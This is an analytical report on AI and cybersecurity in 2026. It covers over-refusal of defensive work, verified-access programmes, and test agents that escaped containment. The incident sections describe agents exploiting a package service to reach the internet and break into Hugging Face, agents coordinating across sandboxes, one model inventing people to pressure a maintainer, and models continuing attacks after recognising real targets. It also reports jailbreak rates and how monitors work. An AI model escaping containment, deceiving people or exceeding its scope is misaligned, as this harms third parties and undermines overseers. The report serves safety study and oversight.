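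Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the responders first tried leading models from commercial providers. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The responders switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines. It helped them work out the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours, while such work usually takes days.

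A record of an attack contains the attacker's commands, so a safeguard that looks for such commands will find them in an honest incident responder's request. The responder may want a timeline of the attack, and a good classifier could take that purpose into account. But an attacker might also want to know exactly how an earlier break-in worked, and the log doesn't show who is reading it.

Log analysis and incident response are both on Anthropic's list of benign uses, so blocking them is a mistake by the company's own standard. Hugging Face didn't name the providers that blocked its requests, so we can't tell whether Anthropic's classifiers were responsible. It also didn't say how many requests they blocked, and we can't tell from this case how often this happens to other responders.

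The damage here seems to have been limited. Bianco writes that the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face's own account doesn't mention a delay. AISI put the replacement model, GLM-5.2, only about four months behind the leading closed models on narrow cyber tasks. Running it in-house also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials within the company. But Hugging Face had unusual expertise in running such models, and another victim might have lost much more time.

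Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. It also wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it passed its feedback to the providers. That seems right. The case shows a serious error in the guardrails, but we would also need to know how many attacks they stop before deciding whether they are too strict.

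### Measuring the cost to defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how often models refuse legitimate defensive requests. It tested three models on 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every prompt came from legitimate defensive work. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

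The refusals were concentrated in important work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system more difficult to attack), 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none about log analysis. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. But these words and claims of permission predicted refusals little better than chance, while the prompt's overall meaning predicted them well. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models respond to how closely a request resembles harmful material rather than to the user's intent.

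Campbell and colleagues found that saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders) seemed to backfire. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that claimed some kind of authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them falsely. When the researchers rephrased the refused prompts without the claim, the refusal rate for prompts that had originally included it fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since a model that refuses a prompt once may accept it on a second try.

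This part of the study deserves some caution because the published percentages imply that only about 130 of the 2,390 prompts included a claim of authorisation. The most dramatic figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both such a claim and an offensive term, seems to be based on about ten prompts.

There are two other reasons not to apply the percentages directly to today's products. The researchers counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, which raises the totals. And all three models date from 2024, so the results don't cover newer models or the classifiers that Anthropic added in 2026. Newer models may even be too permissive. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, which would help the students in the competition but also anyone who lies about being authorised.

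The best evidence on current classifiers comes from Anthropic. The company sampled cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how much of that work each newer model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic chose the test and the grader, but the results are easier to believe because its newest model did not perform best. The sample probably leaves out some of the worst-affected users, because defenders who had already given up on Claude would not appear in it.

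Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged nearly every harmful example in Anthropic's own test set, but that result means little without the false alarm rate. Campbell and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations report both, along with the effect on the work being done. That effect matters because a defensive agent may fail silently after a refusal and report the job as done, whereas a person can rephrase the question in a minute.

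### Complaints and replies

Most complaints from practitioners are about work that Anthropic says it wants to allow. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO in June that Fable 5 had passed his routine incident response and basic forensic tasks to the weaker model. In November, ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) described how Claude had found a flaw in the developer's own product and started fixing it before the safeguards stopped the work. The developer considered applying for an exemption but objected to the wait, the identity check and the data-retention terms. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, through a European host.

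Some of this confusion comes from Anthropic's own documents. The July list counts reverse engineering of malware as benign, but the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warns ordinary users that the company's classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. A defender who read only the July list would not expect that interruption in an emergency.

One founder quoted in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* was more accepting, and thought it better to catch too many people at launch and relax the rules later. Anthropic took roughly the same position when it launched Fable 5. CyberScoop reported that the company admitted the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and promised to reduce false positives. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also states that a block doesn't by itself mean a user has broken the rules. Blocks later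 fell, which suggests that the company meant its promise, though the developer's complaint came after the release of Fable 5.2.

Bianco, who works for the security firm Cisco Talos, makes a more basic objection. He calls the lost time a "safety penalty" and argues that only defenders suffer it, because attackers can pick an open-weight model that doesn't refuse them. He adds that such models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders no longer get a much better model in return for accepting restrictions. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready.

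As Bianco argues, blocking requests to hosted models does little to stop attackers if open-weight models are nearly as good. But defenders can use the same open-weight models, so blocking also does little harm to defenders who have prepared. If the gap is large, blocking hurts defenders more, but it also keeps a much stronger model from attackers. Even a four-month lead gives defenders time to find and fix flaws, as long as they can use the stronger model themselves.

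Defenders who need the strongest model and can't get it are the worst off. A more accurate classifier would help with clear mistakes, such as blocking a developer who is fixing his own product. It would help penetration testers much less, because it can't verify from the conversation that they have permission. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that relax the blocks for professionals they have vetted.

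## Granting access by verified identity

A provider that offers verified access blocks fewer requests from users whose identity and purpose it has checked. This is a form of structured access, which the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed in 2022 as a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it private. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it under rules they can't remove by altering the model. The developer can also set different rules for different people.

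### Why providers check the person

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The request is the same whether the user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them. If the provider knows that the user works on a software company's security team, it has evidence of intent that it couldn't get from the conversation.

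Suppose a provider receives 50,000 requests for dual-use security work, 100 of them from attackers. If it blocks them all, it stops every attacker but also 49,900 legitimate requests. Now suppose it vets its users, and the vetted group sends 40,000 of the legitimate requests and 5 of the malicious ones. If it unblocks only that group, it still stops 95 malicious requests but now blocks 9,900 legitimate ones, without any improvement to its classifier. The benefit depends on how few attackers pass the vetting, and OpenAI tells applicants that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

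### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme originally had one level of access. Since 6 October 2026 it has had three tiers, all covering the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The table is based on Anthropic's guide for applicants.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Penetration testing, red teaming, developing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
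| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Applicants for Defense Access mainly have to prove who they are and describe their work. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number.

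Red Team Access also requires proof that offensive testing is the applicant's job. A testing firm needs one strong credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can produce a recent report or client reference. A company's in-house team needs proof of an established security programme, some evidence of the testers' skill, and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

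Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry. But applicants only attest to their internal security, so a careless company could claim to meet the requirements. For Red Team Access, these include background checks and company-controlled devices.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Operating a power grid doesn't by itself qualify an applicant, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access.

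Some uses remain banned in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. The last ban catches only attackers who reveal their intent. Approved users may still have requests refused or blocked by mistake.

Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. This is a drawback for testers, whose records can amount to a list of unfixed security flaws in a company's network. Organisations that already have an exemption from retention for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work.

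### OpenAI's programme and Project Glasswing

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak Access. It has two tiers, Blue and Red, which roughly match Anthropic's lower two. Blue covers defensive work and is open to individuals. Red, which covers penetration testing and exploit development, is open only to organisations.

The companies differ most in what they give the lower tier. Anthropic includes Mythos, its strongest cyber model, in Defense Access. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but gives them the same safeguards as the public on Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Red users get fewer refusals on those models too, and can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work. Access to GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off until an administrator enables them, and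 in its coding tool Codex the user must switch them on as well. This seems a sensible precaution, since even a penetration tester spends much of the day on work that doesn't need reduced refusals.

Project Glasswing began with a much smaller group. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it publicly, because it judged that the model could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its focus on security. Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

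Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries, were joining the project. The company estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Prioritising organisations with that reach is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, since fixing a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who runs it. But it leaves out many other organisations that also have to secure their own networks.

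The two companies' approaches looked quite different at first but have since become more alike. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as shifting from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Anthropic now takes applications and is moving Glasswing's members into Specialized Access, while OpenAI now requires separate approval for its strongest cyber model.

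Anthropic has also tried restricting what users can ask for. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning product in which Mythos 5 reads a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers can't prompt the model, so they can't ask it for an exploit. This is close to Shevlane's original idea and requires less trust in the user. Some trust is still necessary, because a list of flaws is also useful to someone who has stolen the code.

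### Four hard cases

A researcher who looks for security flaws in her spare time, with no employer or certificates, can get Defense Access by providing a photo ID and a description of her work. That access would let her check whether a flaw is real. But she can't get Red Team Access as an individual, and forming a company wouldn't help much. A new one-person firm wouldn't have a year of registration or two certified testers, so it would need one of the stronger credentials, such as a CVE credit in the firm's name.

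OpenAI would offer her Blue if she had a paid plan and a physical security key. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI's identity process also uses signals such as the health of the user's device. When such checks go wrong, an individual may have little recourse. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing Blue access through a fault that OpenAI confirmed, then failing the new identity check. Support staff said they couldn't change the result. This is one person's account, so we can't tell how common the problem is.

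A firm that tests for clients needs Anthropic to approve it for a tier for its own work, and then to approve each service it sells. Usually the firm's staff operate the model and review its output, and the client receives only the finished report. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak members from using their access for customers and sends such firms to a partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists the consultancies Accenture and KPMG and the security firms NCC Group and SpecterOps among the partners, and says that access to the models stays with the partners.

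These approvals establish that the firm is real and competent, but not that it has permission to test a particular target. If the bakery's tester has Red Team Access and its agent accidentally moves on to the florist's site, the provider will have removed some of the blocks that might have stopped it. Verified access therefore makes scope checks more important for honest firms, because their agents can do more damage by accident.

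These programmes are harder to use in an emergency. Suppose a hospital discovers an intruder on a Friday night and has never applied for access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and lists no faster route for emergencies. On most business products, an administrator then has to assign the access, and getting Mythos through a cloud provider takes about another five business days. By comparison, the responders at Hugging Face finished their analysis in hours. The hospital's best option would probably be to hire an incident response firm that already has access, or to run an open-weight model itself. Organisations that might need Defense Access should therefore apply before an incident, even though they may never use it.

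The last case is a vetted account that an attacker steals. The thief inherits the victim's good name, so the identity check no longer provides any protection. Both companies try to make the theft difficult:

- From 15 December 2026, Anthropic requires even Defense Access organisations to use sign-in methods that a fake login page can't capture. It will also stop accepting long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to a model.
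- OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key and disables password sign-in on their accounts.
- OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* adds that, by default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts programs' requests only from network addresses the customer has listed in advance.

These measures work well against stolen passwords. They are less effective against malware on an approved user's computer, which can act while the user is signed in, and they do nothing against an employee who misuses the access. The provider has to detect the misuse in those cases, which is why Anthropic wants to retain the data. Seat limits help a little by reducing the number of accounts worth stealing.

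### The June 2026 directive

The export controls that took Fable 5 offline on 12 June also overrode Anthropic's decisions about whom to trust. They barred all foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

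Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. DW reported that Mythos 5 was available mostly to vetted organisations. Defenders whom Anthropic had already checked therefore lost access to it because of a reported weakness in the safeguards on the public version. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so Glasswing partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview.

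Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had an interest in objecting, but some of the security press was also sceptical that restrictions could achieve much. That month the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* agreed with the warning and read it as the alliance accepting that nobody could now restrict these capabilities to well-meaning users. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations for AI-driven attacks.

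On 23 June the administration was still debating how to release the two models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 was in use again by 21 August, when Anthropic added it to its scanning product and said it was working with the government to expand Glasswing.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls, and in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* it advised companies to consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality. A provider with such controls could have kept its American customers online. But it would still have had to cut off vetted defenders abroad, who often protect the same software that Americans use.

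### Whether a lead of a few months is worth protecting

The main objection to verified access is that open-weight models soon catch up, and nobody can check who uses them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the maker also can't withdraw copies of a model's weights after releasing them.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag mostly fall between four and seven months. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on narrow tasks and by nearly seven on simulated networks. The open-weight models of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of a model released four months earlier. In October, Lee and Barry of the research group Epoch AI used its index of cyber ability to estimate a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to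 GLM-5.2 (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). AISI and Epoch AI measure the gap differently, so the October figure doesn't show that it is growing again.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the model, released it in August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic had expected many companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 was released less than three months later.

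These findings are a little hard to reconcile. If Lee and Barry are counting back from GLM-5.3's release, their estimate puts it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. Most likely, GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but less well or less often. Also, Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if Z.ai looks reckless. Z.ai did take some care, though. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

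The reply to this objection is that a delay gives defenders time to patch. If a defender finds a flaw with a restricted model in April and every user has the fix by August, an attacker who downloads an equally good model in August can't exploit that flaw. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. But Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Without figures for how many fixes reached users before GLM-5.3 appeared, we can't say how much of the head start defenders used.

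Patching can also help attackers for a while. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the period between Mozilla publishing a fix for its Firefox browser and shipping the update to users. GLM-5.3 turned fixes from that period into working exploits for six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore exploit a flaw that a stronger model helped to fix. The argument for a delay still holds, but defenders' head start has to last until people have installed the update.

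A lead of about half a year seems worth protecting when the software's maker can fix flaws and deliver updates quickly, as the makers of browsers and phones can. It is worth much less to a water company that can update its equipment only once a year. The lead ends once an open-weight model can do the same work. After that, blocking an older closed model mostly inconveniences honest people, so providers should relax the rules for each model as it ages. OpenAI's Blue tier already works a bit like this, with fewer refusals on some older models and the usual safeguards on the newest.

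### Who decides

These programmes also raise a question of fairness, because they let two American companies decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI writes in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it doesn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promises clear, objective criteria instead. Some of its criteria are objective, such as age and a hardware key. But it also weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of opinion and probably favours large, well-known organisations. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

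The evidence requirements have a similar effect. A big company already has the certificates and annual reports that Red Team Access asks for, while a two-person firm in a country with few accredited testers may be just as honest but have none of these documents. Foreign organisations face a further problem at the top tier, Specialized Access. A European grid operator that wants to use it to test its own systems has to go through a review involving the US government, and the June directive showed that the same government can cut off access overnight.

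The companies can answer this complaint fairly well for basic defence. Defense Access costs nothing beyond a paid plan and requires little more than proof of identity, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations securing open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The complaint is stronger for offensive testing, where some gatekeeping is hard to avoid because an unqualified or dishonest user could seriously harm third parties. Rejected applicants have no independent appeal. Anthropic invites them to reapply after seven days with better evidence, but it also judges the new application. In April the company suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals.

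## Keeping a test inside its boundary

Testers get a model with fewer blocks than most users do, and they often turn off most of the remaining blocks for a capability test. Protecting everyone else then depends on containment, the technical barriers around the test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, AISI and Irregular each tested agents that reached real systems unrelated to the tests.

### What an agent may do and what it can do

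Scope sets out what an agent may do, and containment makes some actions impossible. If the bakery's tester tells the agent to leave the florist's site alone, that instruction is part of the scope, and the agent can disobey it. If the tester also sets up the network to drop every connection except those to the bakery, the agent can't reach the florist. The tester still needs to set a scope, because network rules that allow connections to the bakery's server don't block forbidden actions on it.

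In a contained test, a sandbox separates the agent's programs from the machine they run on, and network rules limit which other machines the sandbox can contact. Supporting services that the test may need, such as a store of software packages, are easy to overlook. An agent with no internet connection can still get out if one of these services has a connection and the agent can exploit it to forward requests.

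Testers also have to protect both themselves and outsiders. AISI's sandbox separated the agents from its internal systems, and Anthropic ran its tests on machines with no access to the company's sensitive systems. Neither barrier failed, but they didn't protect outsiders on the internet.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The table compares the incidents by cause. Its last column covers tests of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

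| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended boundary | A sandbox with no direct internet access, plus an internal service for software packages | Simulated networks, with open internet access for downloading tools | A simulated network with no internet access |
| What went wrong | Agents exploited unknown flaws in the package service, which had an internet connection | Agents used the internet against real people and projects, and had no clear rule about its use | A misconfiguration left internet access on, while the prompts told the models there was none |
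| Safeguards off | Classifiers, production system prompt, automatic review of actions | The developers' cyber classifiers | Classifiers and the usual monitoring for misuse |
| Harm | Agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and copied private data and code | No confirmed damage | Agents broke into real organisations and took credentials and data |
| Main remedy | Stronger isolation and monitoring, with a pause in some training | Tighter network controls and live monitoring | Paused the tests, fixed the fault and added safeguards |

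OpenAI's agents broke through a real barrier while the company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their tasks got onto the internet through the package service and then looked for help with the benchmark on other companies' systems. They entered Hugging Face using credentials that its users had accidentally made public and flaws in Hugging Face's software. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI (2026), the company's first disclosure.

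Agents had already gained administrator control of the package service in late June. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff took the service offline in early July, blocked the flaw they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Within about a day, agents reached the internet again by another route through the same service. OpenAI had fixed the flaw but still relied on one piece of software to separate a great many agents from the internet.

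*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a fuller account of the causes. The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that many tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Because the tasks involved existing software, agents often tried to fetch other versions of it, which led them to the package service. The service didn't keep its users apart, so agents in separate sandboxes could find each other and exchange messages. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days, so they could carry out large joint projects.

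The shared package service looks like the most important of these causes. OpenAI reports that one agent gained full control of the machine its sandbox ran on and tried to connect to the internet directly, but the network rules stopped it. It got out only through the package service. Without that service, the other causes would probably have led to a lot of wasted computing and much less harm.

AISI's agents had no such barrier to break, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 122 test runs across seven models, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept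 it.

OpenAI reports that AISI's prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but didn't specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI hadn't thought that models with safety training needed a rule about this. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within the permitted scope, but agents with the correct instructions went outside that scope too.

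Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the view of some commentators that the testers should not have been surprised, since they had asked for hacking and supplied an internet connection. The security expert Bruce Schneier still considered it fair to say, based on the prompts that AISI published, that the models had acted "beyond their authorized scope". I think both points are right in substance, because AISI could have foreseen that agents might misuse an open connection, but deceiving a volunteer is not part of attacking a simulated network.

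Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which the company's models broke into the systems of three organisations. All six took place in or through Irregular's environment. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was on because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

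- In four runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company it was supposed to attack. That company shared its name with a real web domain, so the model attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
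- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these runs dated from April, and Anthropic found them in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check 141,006 past runs.

OpenAI's account of its own tests at Irregular closely resembles the Opus 4.7 case. A fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. Neither company says whether the two cases involved the same website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the name clash to a human oversight. Meta also disclosed an incident, which a spokesperson traced to the same fault in the testing environment, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. The three laboratories' disclosures therefore mostly reflect one tester's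 mistake rather than three independent failures of containment.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. The false prompt explains much of the models' behaviour. Test networks often contain realistic details, so a convincing target isn't strong evidence that the target is real, and a model that has been told it is offline has a reason to dismiss such evidence. But the prompt doesn't explain everything. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real but continued. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. Only the newest model stopped, and Anthropic sensibly warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

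### The hundredfold drop

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often an agent working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure outside its task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI used its production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions for a model in a product) instead of the short, generic prompts it uses to test research models.

This is promising because testers could keep such safeguards on during a test. A classifier that blocks exploits would ruin a capability test, but an instruction to stay inside the sandbox needn't lower the score on any task with a legitimate solution. Nor need a gate like those in ScopeJudge, which checks whether an action is in scope, regardless of whether it is offensive. OpenAI replayed some of the incident's runs through its action reviewer and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous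 actions in each.

Still, a company's retrospective test is limited evidence. OpenAI designed this one around a failure it already understood, and a good result helps its argument that its products are safe. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives a ratio without the underlying rates. It credits the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another. In both descriptions the harness and the prompt changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

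The outside investigation can't fill these gaps. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI not to assess the safeguards or the planned remedies, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access METR wants in future cases. Investigators would be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents and, ideally, remove parts of the data to measure how the model's behaviour changes.

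Even a true hundredfold drop might not be enough at this scale. If 1,000 of 20,000 agents would attack shared systems without the extra safeguards, ten still would with them, and one that got out could share the route with the rest. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, but it gives no figures. Neither claim removes the need for containment that works when the model misbehaves.

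### Stronger boundaries

OpenAI now requires high-risk code from its models to run in virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer and isolate the code from the real one more firmly than lighter sandboxes do. It has also removed the package service from its research sandboxes. The sandbox and the wider computing cluster have separate network controls, which the company says a compromised machine shouldn't be able to loosen.

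The two sets of controls help most if they fail independently. Suppose each stops 99 out of 100 attempts to get out. If their failures are unrelated, only 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past both. If both rely on the same package service, one flaw there can let an attempt past both, and the escape rate may rise to about 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 10,000, 20,000 attempts would produce two escapes on average, so a tester also needs a way to notice an escape and stop the run.

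AISI's tests need to stay somewhat realistic, and real attackers have the internet, so AISI is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges. These could let an agent download a tool without letting it write to a stranger. AISI used to allow internet access by default but now requires a justification for each evaluation. It is also adding live monitoring that can block actions, and checks that each task can be solved within its scope.

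To prevent a case like Irregular's, testers need to check every route to the internet before the models start, and confirm that what the prompt tells them about the network is true. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have used the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope. Using a web address ending in ".test", which can't belong to a real company, would also have avoided the name clash, although a model might recognise the address as fake and behave differently.

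A single check before launch isn't enough, because staff keep changing the systems around a test, and several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap. OpenAI has therefore started using its own models to attack its research environments and look for ways out. This is a good use of a capable model, but a clean result only means that this model didn't find a way out, and the next model may be better at finding one.

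OpenAI also slowed its research. By late August it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on the latest models it meant to release, and it was holding back its largest planned run. Some research workloads were slowly resuming under the new controls, while others still needed upgrades. The company also now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In late June, on-call staff had investigated an alert about the ExploitGym agents and advised that the run didn't need to stop.

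OpenAI's new rules bar high-risk research workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. If a task needs web content, these workloads can use only a cached copy. Other workloads may still be allowed to fetch live pages, on a case-by-case basis. The company is also developing tools to find and stop test runs quickly.

A tester could back up such rules with a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a cyber test, the tester might claim that agents can't reach the internet, and support this with a list of every service they can contact and the results of attempts to get out through each one. Anyone writing a safety case for ExploitGym would have had to ask what the package service could connect to. But the argument depends on the list being complete, and a reviewer can easily approve a persuasive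 document that leaves out a service.

Outside testers don't yet have a common standard for keeping a test inside its boundary. In August, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with them, how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, passwords, monitoring and stopping a test. It planned to bring together government institutes, independent evaluators and other laboratories to work on shared practices. Irregular was developing a white paper on how to contain cyber tests and run them safely, and OpenAI expected to contribute. Shared rules would help a small tester that has never had to contain a model this capable. But the laboratories shouldn't write them alone, because a laboratory could use strict rules to keep out a tester whose results it disliked.

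### Who answers for harm to third parties

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test, and neither had the companies that models attacked from Irregular's environment. The agents can't pay compensation, so the question is which organisation should pay it.

Criminal law is a poor fit because computer-crime laws generally punish people who knowingly or intentionally enter a system without permission, and these testers didn't mean their agents to do so. A victim would more likely bring a civil claim for negligence, which usually means proving that someone failed to take reasonable care against a harm they could have foreseen. Testers will now find it harder to argue that such harm was unforeseeable. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's client note *What Anthropic’s July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* cautions that two disclosures don't make an industry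 pattern but concludes that the risk is "no longer hypothetical".

The case for holding the tester responsible is that it controls the environment. Irregular ran the machines with the unwanted connection and chose the fictional name, and checking either could have prevented some of the harm. AISI decided to give its agents internet access, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had "explicitly told" them what they couldn't do there. If the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply has to pay for it, that party has a good reason to prevent it. The model's provider often can't inspect an outside tester's network, and a tester that lets the provider supervise everything is less independent.

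On the other hand, the provider trained the model, and some of the causes lie in that training. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its research model for getting around obstacles in its environment, which no outside tester could have corrected. The provider also decides whether to give testers a model with its safeguards off, and in Anthropic's case the company's own prompt contained the false statement about the internet. Some testers also couldn't pay for the harm they might cause. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular raised $80 million in 2025, but a university group could never pay for the damage from a serious break-in.

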